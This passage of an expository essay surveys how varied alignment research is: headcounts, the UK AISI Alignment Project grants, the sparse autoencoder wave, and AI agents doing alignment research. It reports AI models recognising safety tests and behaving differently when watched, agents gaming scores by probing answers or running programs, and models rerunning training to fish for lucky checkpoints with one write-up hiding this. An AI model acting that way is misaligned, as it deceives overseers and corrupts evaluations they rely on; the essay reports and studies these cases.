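The review classifies most directions by the difficulty of alignment they are designed for: 21 aim at an average case, 16 at a pessimistic one and 14 at the worst. People are less evenly spread, because iterative alignment, by far the largest direction, is in the average-case group. Eight theory directions have staff estimates, which total between 14 and 73 people. One of the eight, with ten people at most, is based on the worry that later AI may use a different kind of computation. Adding another direction to the average-case group would do little to protect the field against a shared failure.

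### Who works on aligning superintelligence?

In 2026 two people who work on AI safety published a post called *PSA*, which claimed that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligent AI. They had met someone who thought a large part of the safety community did. They listed as exceptions the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that pursues a theoretical approach of Paul Christiano's; a new organisation called Sequent; parts of Google DeepMind; and some scattered individuals. They thought most others did indirect work, such as control, policy or measuring dangerous capabilities. They didn't call this a mistake, and neither of them worked on alignment. They later called their original title "unnecessarily provocative" and said they had no strong opinion on where to draw the line between direct and indirect work.

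In reply, someone who considers ARC's work some of the most promising in the field estimated that a few hundred people do direct alignment work. This includes research on supervising AI systems, how training generalises, interpretability and provoking bad behaviour in tests. The respondent agreed that incremental improvements attract much more investment than methods meant to work at any level of capability, partly because many researchers now hope to align slightly superhuman systems first and go on from there. They granted that incremental methods might fail if AI starts to improve very quickly, but called it "a definitional stretch" to say that these methods don't count as alignment.

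Another participant asked whether the post meant alignment methods that work for AI of any ability, or methods that work for the earliest superintelligent systems. The second goal may be much easier, and might be enough if those systems have time to work out how to align their successors. The same person noticed that the post counted research on debate but left out similar work on current models, though neither is expected to work at every level of capability.

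The possible counts differ by more than a factor of ten, and the groups overlap:

| Who counts | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| The eight theory directions with staff estimates | 14–73 |
| People who do direct alignment work, including incremental work | A few hundred |
| Technical staff at AI safety organisations | 620 |
| Company teams that train models to behave well | Over 500 |

Much of the disagreement is about whether research on weak systems teaches anything about strong ones. Some participants argued that practice usually comes before theory. People canned food about 50 years before germ theory explained why it worked, and built steam engines about a century before thermodynamics. Others answered that those inventors could survive their mistakes, and that theory helps most when the first attempt has to succeed, because someone who knows about germs will think of boiling the can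 straight away. That seems right, but it doesn't show that anyone can finish the theory in time. One defender of theory admitted that theory without experiments has a poor record, and preferred it only because the experiment could kill everyone.

### A fund for underrated areas

By any of these counts, few people work on the foundations. In July 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, set up a fund that partly addresses this, The Alignment Project, with an initial £15 million. The project said in its launch post that it had deliberately chosen areas "that we think the AI safety community currently underrates".

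AISI arranged its research questions by academic discipline so that a cryptographer or an economist could quickly find the relevant ones. In the UK government's official grant listing, *The Alignment Project*, it also welcomed people from fields where no one had considered alignment before. This is a sensible way to recruit outsiders. In biomedical subfields, outsiders brought most of the new ideas after a leading scientist died. AISI's approach also avoids Refine's problem of advertising mainly to people who already read about alignment.

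The choice of areas still reflected the interests of the people who made it. The Alignment Project acknowledged that many of its questions concerned scalable oversight and debate because its researchers and their collaborators had worked on those topics, and it promised to develop other areas later. UK AISI also quotes two of its seven advisers, the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, who support the fund because it seeks methods with provable guarantees. Few alignment researchers work on such methods, so this preference probably adds variety to the field, even if the fund itself supports a narrower range of work.

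Only part of the money is public. The backers include the Canadian and Australian governments, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, and several charities and investors. By February 2026 the total had reached £27 million, about a fifth of it from OpenAI. OpenAI says its grant does not influence which projects win funding. The project's dependence on company money may matter more over time, since a company can decline to pay for another round.

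Some grants also come with computing power and access to commercial models. A participant in the 2026 exchange doubted that outsiders could still contribute much, because the companies share less than they used to and outsiders can rarely train large models. Cloud computing credits reduce the second problem, but they don't let a university team see how a company trains its best system.

### From 800 applications to 60 grants

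UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI assessed each for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability, and shortlisted 101. Its staff then helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and expert reviewers and a moderation board chose 60. According to the UK government, the winners came from eight countries.

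Only about one applicant in eight reached the shortlist, but more than half of those got a grant. Most of the selection therefore happened before anyone had written a full proposal. Judging ideas by whether they are feasible and actionable may count against strange ones, whose practical use is often unclear at first. Helping applicants with their proposals probably improved them, but it also gave AISI's researchers a chance to pass on their own assumptions, which was Shimi's complaint about mentors.

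The grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000. If a researcher costs £90,000 a year including overheads, the average grant pays for five years of one person's work, and all 60 together pay for 300 years, about as much as the 620 people at AI safety organisations do in six months. That is a large addition for a single round of grants.

Studies of other fields mostly favour spreading money this widely, but some of the grants may be too short. Four Canadian projects each get $165,000 for one year, with a possible second year (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). A physicist new to alignment could spend much of the first year learning what the problem is.

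### What the winners work on

AISI mentions mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science among the winners' fields. Two economists, Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, are working with colleagues to apply mechanism design to AI systems. Mechanism design is the study of rules that lead people to act well even when they know things the rule-maker doesn't. The team also studies what a designer can gain by making a system forget, which nobody can do with a human employee. For example, a system that can't remember past conversations would have difficulty carrying out a plan that spans several of them. The Toulouse School of Economics's *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026) announces another economics project, on trust between people and AI.

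Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training. With a standard optimiser, nobody can predict which of many possible solutions the network will reach. Their method is designed to reach solutions with known probabilities, and they will test whether this lets them steer training away from simple, misaligned solutions and towards more complex, aligned ones.

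Several winners are statisticians or use statistics. As Brooks explains, Bei Jiang at the University of Alberta is adapting tools for estimating the probability of very rare events. Ordinary testing is impractical for this because if a model does something dangerous in one conversation in a million, a tester needs about three million conversations for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. Linglong Kong, also at Alberta, asks whether corrective training is a reliable safeguard when a model's bad behaviour resists it. In Toronto, Yonatan Kahn plans to train models on simulated particle physics data. Because he knows what produced the data, he can check whether a model has learned the underlying causes.

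Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes two more projects. Benjamin Van Roy will build a mathematical model of how training can produce a catastrophically misaligned system, and a team led by John Duchi will study what data an AI system needs to reflect people's honest preferences.

AISI also funded an existing direction. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing Scientist AI, a system with one part that proposes hypotheses and another that checks them. LawZero trains the checking part to have as little agency as possible, meaning as little tendency to pursue goals of its own. Arb Research estimates that between one and ten people work on this direction, so extra money could make a real difference, though the direction had several funders before AISI. Bengio also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board.

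The projects span an impressive range of disciplines, but their assumptions vary less. Jiang brings new tools to the problem of rare failures, but her project, like most alignment research, is about language models. The economists' work depends less on AI systems being language models, since their results could apply to any system that responds to incentives. But it assumes that AI systems have fairly stable preferences, and language models may not. If they don't, the economists' work would fail for a different reason from most of the field's. A funder of independent directions should want projects that differ in this way.

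### Results so far, and no second round

The projects have had little time to produce results, since AISI announced the grants only in February 2026. An early paper that credits the fund, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), came out in September. Midtraining is a stage between a model's initial training on huge amounts of text and its later training in how to behave. Researchers use it to teach a model about the values it should have. In March, OpenAI had published its own study of how well this works. Such checks are valuable, but companies already care about this direction, so it isn't neglected. The paper also thanks a second funder, Coefficient Giving, so only part of the credit belongs to the Alignment Project.

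In February, AISI promised to open applications for a second round that summer. The fund's homepage, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, now says without explanation that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although AISI expects to offer other academic grants.

Losing the second round would weaken the case for the first. Scherer's calculations favoured spreading risky projects over two rounds, because the funder can use what it learned from the first. With a second round, AISI could give more money to the projects that look promising, drop the others and fill gaps in the portfolio. Without one, many of the economists and physicists may return to their old subjects when the money runs out, just as they have learned enough to be useful in alignment. Other funders could support the best of them, but someone would have to identify them first.

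### One organisation with four times the money

In July 2026, Coefficient Giving, a large American philanthropic funder, took the opposite approach and committed $160 million to a single organisation, Resolution, which *PSA* had listed as Sequent. Resolution was founded in June, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026), which quotes Coefficient Giving's chief executive calling the commitment "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet".

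According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is certain and the other $52 million depends on how well the organisation hires and how much computing power it needs. The Alignment Project's £27 million is worth about $36 million, so Resolution will get 3 to 4.5 times as much as all 60 projects together. The same money would have paid for roughly 180 to 265 average Alignment Project grants.

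Resolution believes that superintelligence might arrive within a few years, and that AI companies work faster than universities and small nonprofits because they have more resources and get quicker feedback. It therefore wants a critical mass of excellent researchers working closely together on several related areas, with plenty of computing power. AI systems would do part of the theoretical work. The grant took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation, while the Alignment Project took about seven months from its launch to its first awards.

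A single organisation can also move people from a failing area to a better one, as Oppenheimer did at Los Alamos. AISI can't do this with grantees in eight countries. But Resolution's areas have the same leaders and probably share some assumptions. For instance, they all depend to some extent on researchers being able to judge whether AI-assisted theory is right. A computer can check a proof, but not whether the theorem captures what people mean by a safe system. If Resolution's researchers often misjudge this, several areas could fail together.

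The conditional $52 million does little to reduce this risk because it depends on hiring and computing needs, whereas the conditional money in Nelson's plan depends on whether the research is working. Resolution also pays well above the usual rates at universities and nonprofits, so it will probably draw some researchers away from smaller research directions, perhaps including the Alignment Project's own grantees.

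Coefficient Giving also supports many of the other directions in Arb Research's list, and it paid for the list itself. Resolution will pass on a small part of its grant to outside researchers. The two approaches could help each other, like the two kinds of scientist in Thoma's simulations. Researchers on AISI's sixty projects could explore different directions, and Resolution has the money to pursue what they find, if its own researchers follow work outside the organisation.

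### What would show that the spread worked

AISI already has a comparison group, the 41 shortlisted applicants who did not get a grant. Two years after the grants end, it could count how many people in each group still work on alignment and how many have developed ideas that researchers elsewhere use. If a fifth of the unfunded applicants were still working on alignment, a comparison of groups this size would probably detect an effect if funding raised the share to nearly half, but could easily miss an increase to 30 percent. The reviewers also presumably chose the stronger applicants, so the fairest comparison is between those who narrowly won a grant and those who narrowly missed one, which leaves even fewer people.

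That comparison would test whether the money changed what people work on, but not whether it made the field more varied. To test variety, AISI could ask judges to list what must be true for each funded project to help, as Dung and Mai did for seven safety techniques. The judges would do the same for 60 projects drawn at random from Arb Research's list, without knowing which projects AISI had funded. If the funded projects depend on today's language models as often as the others do, the fund has brought in new disciplines without adding much protection against projects failing for the same reason.

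The number of failures would be informative too. If each project has a one in ten chance of producing a method that other researchers adopt, about 54 of the 60 should fail. A final report in which most of them succeed would suggest that AISI chose safe projects or set a low standard for success. AISI's grantees have little reason to publish their failures unless AISI asks them to. Without those reports, the next economist new to alignment may spend a year on an idea that one of the 60 projects has already ruled out.

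## Sparse autoencoders: many groups on one direction

The Alignment Project funded sixty ideas that had little in common. In interpretability, the study of how AI systems work inside, many researchers instead focused on one method, the sparse autoencoder, starting in 2023. In 2025, one of the leading groups concluded that the field had put too much into it.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model processes text by computing long lists of numbers called activations. A single number rarely stands for a single idea. The usual explanation is that the model has more concepts than neurons, so it represents each concept as a direction, which is a combination of many neurons, and the directions overlap. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call these directions features and try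 to label each one by reading the texts in which it is most active.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form of a sparse autoencoder. For an activation h, the autoencoder calculates a list z of feature strengths, most of them zero, and rebuilds the activation as b + Dz, where D contains the dictionary's directions and b is a constant. Training lowers the sum of the reconstruction error, ‖h − (b + Dz)‖², and λ times a penalty for using many features.

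Suppose an activation has only two numbers, (3, 4), and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can rebuild the activation exactly by combining the first two directions with strengths 3 and 4, or by using the third alone with strength 5. A common penalty adds up the strengths, which gives 7 for the pair and 5 for the third direction, so training favours the third. If that direction is active mainly in texts about cooking, a researcher may label it "cooking".

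The penalty also makes the estimated strengths too low, which researchers call shrinkage. If λ is 0.4 and the third direction has strength z, training minimises (5 − z)² + 0.4z, which is lowest at z = 4.8 instead of 5. Some later designs avoid shrinkage by keeping a fixed number of the strongest features instead of penalising strength.

A deeper problem is that the features aren't unique. Christopher Potts of Stanford points out in *Methodological disaster zone* that different dictionaries can rebuild the same activations perfectly with equally few features. A readable feature may therefore not be a concept the model uses.

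### Why so many groups took it up

Interpretability researchers had been stuck for several years on neurons that respond to unrelated things. Sharkey, in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, credits a 2022 study of very small networks with starting the search for a practical solution. Neuroscientists had been using one, sparse dictionaries, since the 1990s. In 2023 a team at Conjecture and another at Anthropic applied them to language models and found many features that people could interpret.

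Anthropic then released a public version of Claude with the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge turned up, and the model talked about the bridge constantly. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, an interpretability researcher, recalls in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* that enthusiasm peaked in 2024. He attributes much of the enthusiasm to the charisma of Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, and to the number of young researchers Nanda was mentoring.

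The method also suited newcomers. Each flaw, such as shrinkage, was a well-defined problem, and anyone with a new design could show that it rebuilt activations more accurately with the same number of features. This kind of work was close to what Kuhn called normal science. But people wanted to understand the model, and accurate reconstruction was only a stand-in for that.

### Google DeepMind's test

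In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Nanda's team published a test of whether sparse autoencoders were useful for anything outside interpretability. The task was to detect harmful requests to a chatbot. Some requests included a jailbreak, text meant to get round the model's safety training.

The simple alternative was a linear probe, which multiplies each number in an activation by a weight learned from labelled examples and adds up the results. The team compared this with probes that used only one or a few of the autoencoder's features. They expected the restricted probes to do better on unfamiliar requests, because a probe limited to a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data. They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks that the training set did not contain.

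The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The score is the chance that a detector rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. A single autoencoder feature could not separate even the training examples. About 20 features together did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The autoencoders also lost relevant information, since a linear probe trained on the rebuilt activations scored about 0.05 lower on unfamiliar prompts than one trained on the originals.

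The reason the features did badly is less clear. The autoencoders may have missed the right concepts, or harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. The team later doubted that even a perfect autoencoder should have won. The comparison was also slightly unfair to the autoencoders, because they had helped clean the data. One feature that responded to question marks led the team to notice that only the harmless examples contained questions. If the team had not fixed this, the linear probe might have learned to detect questions.

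Smith and colleagues would not have changed course over this result alone, but other groups had similar findings. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested probes on many datasets under difficult conditions, such as scarce or mislabelled data. Sparse autoencoder features sometimes did better than ordinary methods on a single dataset, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent gain. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they describe being "initially tricked by promising results", which disappeared whenever they tried hard to find a good simple method for comparison. Other groups had reported disappointing results from using sparse autoencoders to remove knowledge from models and to steer their behaviour.

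Google DeepMind's team therefore gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders lower priority, but it still recommended the method for exploring puzzling behaviour.

### Simple methods first

That December the team turned the decision into a general programme. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* drops complete reverse-engineering as the team's main aim, though it calls that aim "one bet among many" for the field. It recommends that researchers start from a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI and find a task on today's models that measures progress on it. They should first try the methods that take the least effort, and develop new ones only if those fail. It also recommends giving exploratory projects a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, before reviewing whether they have found anything.

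The team's main example came from Anthropic's pre-release tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to zero, largely because the model recognised the tests. When researchers subtracted a direction in its activations associated with being tested, the model misbehaved about 8 percent of the time. They got the best direction from one pair of contrasting prompts. Sparse autoencoders did no better, despite years of work aimed partly at finding cleaner directions.

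Google DeepMind also criticised its own earlier work on sparse autoencoders, which had taken up much of 2024. It felt it had learned little in the first six months about whether they could make activations readable. Better reconstruction scores didn't help, because nobody knew what score would be good enough.

One critic replied that this way of choosing projects steers people away from important discoveries. Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world, and certainly not within ten years. The team accepted that some researchers should follow their curiosity but thought too many already did. It also acknowledged that a method in its programme can succeed on the chosen task without helping with the real problem. For example, a lie detector might catch only models that openly write about lying.

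### The groups that continued

Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the more ambitious goal within days in a personal essay, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argued that people who understand why a safety method works are more likely to know when it will stop working. He had also moved on from sparse autoencoders to training language models whose own connections are sparse. In 2022, researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain one simple behaviour. Gao's team could explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But it had to train these models from scratch, and Gao accepts that the approach can't itself scale to the most capable systems.

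Sharkey's group had already moved from sparse autoencoders to parameter decomposition, which splits up a network's weights instead of its activations. The pieces have to add up to the original network, so they can't leave out part of it the way a dictionary of features can.

Anthropic kept using sparse autoencoders and in *Circuits Updates* (2026) called them "a valuable tool" for studying safety-related behaviour. Its researchers take a conversation in which a model did something worrying, look at which features were active, and use those features to search other conversations. This is difficult because even a short conversation can produce thousands of feature activations, many of them about grammar.

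Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme therefore averaged the activations over a whole turn of conversation before training the autoencoder. They tested this on a reply that wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The ordinary features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest averaged feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. Another model compared the two sets of features and rated the averaged ones better as a full description of a turn 77 percent of the time. The averaged features were worse for picking a turn out of ten, with a success rate of 74 percent, compared with 95 percent for the ordinary features.

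Anthropic and Google DeepMind disagree less than their decisions suggest. Google DeepMind thinks sparse autoencoders are good for discovering things nobody was looking for, which is what Anthropic uses them for. The method does worse when researchers already know what they want to detect and can collect labelled examples.

### Where the method stands in late 2026

Researchers have continued to produce many studies of sparse autoencoders. Lamsiyah and colleagues reviewed 138 studies on language alone and found that many disagreements come from differences in tasks and comparison methods. In one test of making a model answer in a chosen language, a direction taken straight from the activations scored 84.5, and one from a sparse autoencoder scored 42.3. But the two directions came from different layers, so the autoencoder may not explain the whole difference.

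*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) raises a more basic doubt about whether autoencoders find the true features. On artificial data where those features were known, three of four leading designs found only 7 to 9 percent of them, even though they accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the activations. On real models, autoencoders whose important parts were set at random and never trained did about as well as normal ones on some standard tests. With tens of thousands of features, some will match almost any concept by chance. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds that two autoencoders can behave alike without finding the same features.

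These findings also cast doubt on some of the earlier successes, because a high score on those tests was weaker evidence than people had thought. Researchers still propose new designs, but they test at least some of them with stricter comparisons. For example, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares probes on its features with probes on the full activations and on randomly chosen features.

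### What the crowding cost and what it produced

The clearest drawback of so many groups working on sparse autoencoders is the other work they didn't do. Linear probes took little compute and were already familiar, yet Smith and colleagues were surprised by how well they worked and thought companies could use them to monitor models for unsafe behaviour. Somebody might have established this sooner if there had been less excitement about sparse autoencoders. The groups also shared a measure of success, so for a while many of them made progress on reconstruction without learning whether the method was useful.

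In return, the field got tools that no small group could have built. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) provides sparse autoencoders and related tools for every layer of a family of open models. To make it, the team stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters. The team had given this research lower priority nine months earlier, but released the tools because other people could still use them. Neuronpedia (2026), a website where anyone can look up features, has worked with both Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

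The field also reached a conclusion about the strongest hopes for sparse autoencoders fairly quickly, about a year and a half after the first papers applying them to language models, whereas doctors took decades to return to the bacterial explanation of ulcers. The conclusion was more convincing because several groups tried different tasks, though the groups weren't all independent. Rajamanoharan and Nanda co-wrote Kantamneni and colleagues' study and were also on Google DeepMind's team.

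Researchers can give too much weight to a prominent group's verdict. Sharkey thought Google DeepMind's result was the last straw for many people, and Garriga-Alonso began to meet researchers who told him that sparse autoencoders simply don't work, which he considers an overcorrection. The method survived because enough groups had their own reasons to keep working on it.

### The same people on ten methods

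Whether these researchers would have learned as much from working on ten separate methods depends on how much work it takes to reach a convincing verdict on one. Suppose, as an illustration, that 80 people worked on sparse autoencoders for the 18 months before Google DeepMind's announcement, a total of 120 person-years. Arb Research's range for such work in 2025 includes 80. Split across ten methods, they would have formed ten teams of eight. If a convincing verdict takes 120 person-years, each team would have needed 15 years. If it takes 12 person-years, the field would have had ten verdicts in the same 18 months.

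The lower figure has some support, since Smith and colleagues' report had only eight authors. But they relied on autoencoders that many people had worked to improve. If a small team had run the same test in 2023 and failed, others could reasonably have blamed the crude early designs. By 2025 that explanation was weaker, because newer designs reconstructed activations more accurately but didn't produce better probes. Parameter decomposition also grew out of problems that people had found in sparse autoencoders, so a team starting on it in 2023 would have known less about what to fix.

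The ten methods would also have needed different assumptions. Linear probes and sparse autoencoders both treat a concept as a direction in a model's activations, so both could miss the most important concepts if those aren't represented that way. A researcher who switches between these two methods adds less variety than one who switches to parameter decomposition.

Nobody can observe what the ten teams would have found. It is hard even to guess fairly which methods they would have chosen, because anyone guessing today knows which ideas later looked promising.

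## AI agents: when starting a new direction becomes cheap

Splitting 80 interpretability researchers across ten methods seems to leave too few people for each one, because people have to do all the work. AI agents could do some of it. An agent is a language model that works in a loop on a computer, where it can write code, run an experiment, read the output and choose what to run next. If agents can take a method from idea to result in a few days, a field can try ten methods without dividing its staff. But people still need time to choose the questions and to read and check the results.

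### What one attempt costs

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared models with human experts on the part of research that comes after choosing a question. It used eight new problems in AI development, such as how to select training data. The model or expert only designed experiments and interpreted the results. A separate coding agent, the same for everyone, wrote and ran the code, so programming skill made no difference. Each attempt could use one high-end chip for 40 hours and last up to five days. At least two of the 24 experts tried each problem, and the best human attempt on each became the standard.

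The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, so it reached the same score in less than half the computing time. This estimate is rough because it is based on only eight problems, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Because experiments ran one at a time, higher efficiency saves serial time, which adding researchers can't do.

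The problems were unusually easy to score, though. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of them, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times that of experts who had seen the rule. Models were also worse than experts at judging whether an improvement was real. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs and then ignored any gain smaller than that variation, while one leading model rarely repeated an experiment.

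None of the 540 model solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature. But none of the experts' solutions did either, so the test may leave little room for invention.

Other researchers have automated the trials themselves. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that tests many model-generated ideas in parallel. The system could implement a large share of the ideas. A search guided by the test results found a training method that scored 69.4 percent, compared with 48 percent for a standard method.

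The saving shrinks once somebody has to check the result. If a careful check takes an expert 25 hours at $119 an hour, the salary in Jaffe and Sherburn's calculation, it adds about $3,000 to every attempt. A budget of $100,000 would then pay for about 350 unchecked attempts by agents, 30 checked ones, or eight checked attempts by people. Checking therefore reduces the agents' cost advantage from 32 times to nearly four times.

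### Nine agents with different starting points

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues used agents at Anthropic to work on an alignment problem, how to train a strong model when the only supervision comes from a weaker one. People may one day face a similar problem in supervising systems more capable than themselves. A method scores 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would have after training on the correct answers. For example, if the teacher is right 60 percent of the time and training on correct answers gives 80 percent, a method that reaches 70 percent scores 0.5.

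Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, and the best scored 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working in parallel and sharing their findings and code, reached 0.97 in five days. The nine agents cost about $18,000 in total, or $22 an hour each.

Wen and colleagues also compared two teams of nine agents. In one, each agent started with a different, loosely described research direction. In the other, the agents had no assigned directions and soon converged on a few methods, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. The team with assigned directions improved much faster and ended with a higher score.

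To measure the crowding, another copy of Claude sorted the ideas into eleven families, and the researchers calculated the entropy, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of agents working on family i. Nine agents working on nine different families have an entropy of 3.2 bits. If seven agents work on one family and the other two each work on a family of their own, the entropy falls to 1.0 bits, about the same as for an even split between two families. Assigning directions to the agents largely prevented this fall in entropy.

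This is about as close as anyone has come to a controlled test of whether variety speeds up alignment research, and the more varied team did better. But the main comparison had only one team of each kind, and the assigned directions were also hints from people who knew the subject. Somebody could separate the effect of variety from the effect of the hints by starting all nine agents on the same good direction and seeing how much of the advantage remains.

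Detailed plans worked worse than loose directions. When Claude wrote a large pool of specific ideas in advance, a disproportionate share again involved self-training. Many ideas that sounded sensible failed in practice, after the agents had committed to them and wasted computing time. Several directions that the researchers had expected to fail succeeded, and Wen and colleagues wonder whether a field needs good taste in ideas or just enough diversity. Relying on diversity seems reasonable when an attempt takes few resources and a computer can score it, as in this experiment.

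The best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, but another top method failed on coding. When the team tried one on a production model, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. Some changed one answer at a time and used the score to work out which answers were correct. On coding problems, agents ran the programs to see which ones worked, so they needed neither the weak teacher nor the strong model. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks, and they concluded that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can't exploit.

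### Open-ended research

Agents have done worse when they had to invent something. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave two models 3,000 hours of chip time each to develop a new training method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) compares the results with a recent method developed by people, which neither model had seen. In that method, a model learns from its own mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15 percent after an adjustment for slower training. It seems to have done this by copying older methods. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

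Both models overstated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a good score, which Fable 5 described in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 20 runs of a useless method will score about 1.9 points above its average. Sol's write-up did not mention the repeated runs, so the researchers had to check everything themselves.

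*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on whole projects instead of a single invention. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the research questions of two unpublished papers, one on the personas that language models adopt and one on detecting changes in the data a model receives. They had six days, $3,000 of model use, and access to chips and the internet. The researchers who wrote each paper then judged the agents' version as if they were reviewing it for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

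They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done the engineering without help, including running hundreds of experiments, which most of the project's collaborators had not expected. Their initial hypotheses were close to those of the human authors, but they dropped the ambitious ones within ten hours because of small or badly designed tests. In the personas project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Neither agent made a major change to its approach after that, and both finished with more than half their model budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats.

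The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Two papers are also a very small sample, though a different model made nearly all of the same mistakes on one of them. Stronger models have been released since both studies, so these failures may already be less common.

Dropping a good idea too early could do lasting harm if other people believe the result. One reviewer objected that an agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed. Palmer made a similar mistake when he looked for stomach bacteria with the wrong stain. A field that runs a thousand quick trials could wrongly reject many ideas this way, and each rejection would make later researchers less likely to test the idea properly.

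### Choosing what to work on

TasteVal gave the models their questions. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a separate test with a similar name, asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. On 92 pairs, Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. The estimated figure for another human researcher was 77 percent, after the researchers discussed their disagreements.

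Differences in judges' accuracy matter more when there are many proposals. If eight proposals compete in a knockout tournament, the best has to win three comparisons. A judge who is right 60 percent of the time picks it in 22 percent of tournaments, and one who is right 77 percent of the time picks it in 46 percent. "Best" here means the proposal experienced researchers prefer, and they could all be wrong about which one will help.

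The pattern is similar in political science. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. If this holds in alignment, agents will be most useful to researchers who already have a direction but lack the people to pursue it.

### Are many copies of one model independent?

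A thousand copies of a model have the same training, so they tend to propose the same ideas. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train a small image classifier as fast as possible, in which every run of two older models settled on slightly shortening the training schedule. In *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026), a model suggested one research direction to each of 24 researchers, and four of them received ideas that overlapped with someone else's.

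Using models from several companies may help less than one would hope. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that different models often give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, most of the answers fell into two groups. *IDEAFix* (2026) found that prompts designed to encourage creativity made individual ideas more novel, but ideas from different companies' models remained similar.

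This evidence is weaker than it looks. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objects that the original study counted answers as similar too easily and never measured how people respond to the same requests. Human researchers also converge on the same topics, as they did on sparse autoencoders. It is therefore unclear whether models are more alike than people, but copies of one model clearly provide less variety than their number suggests.

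Suppose there are ten possible directions, and a model chooses one of them 60 percent of the time and each of the other nine equally often. If nine copies choose separately, the chance that at least one tries a particular unpopular direction is about 34 percent. With a hundred copies, it is 99 percent. Running many copies can therefore compensate for a strong preference, though about 60 of the hundred will choose the same direction. Adding copies doesn't help with directions the model never generates.

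AI agents make people with unusual views more valuable, because one person can now get a first test of a strange idea without hiring a team. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, nine short descriptions were enough to keep the agents working in different directions. But the descriptions only changed where the agents started. The agents had the same training, so they could misread evidence in the same way. If they always do, agreement between two copies adds no confirmation, unlike agreement between two independent teams.

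### AI use and the range of topics in science

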